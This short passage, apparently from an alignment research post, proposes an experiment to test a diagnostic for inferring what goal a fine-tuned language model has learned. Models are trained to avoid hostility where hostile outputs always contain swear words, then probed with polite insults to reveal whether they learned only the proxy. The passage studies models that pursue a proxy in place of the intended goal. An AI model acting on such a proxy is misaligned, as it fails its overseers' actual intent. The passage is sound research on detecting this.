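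The experiment with swear words would be an easy way to test the diagnostic. One team could penalise hostility on prompts where hostile completions always contain swear words, then use polite insults to check which goal each tuned model had learned. A second team, without knowing the results, would infer a reward for each model and predict its completions on new prompts. Since the first team would know which models had learned only to avoid swear words, correctly inferring that proxy would then count as a success.
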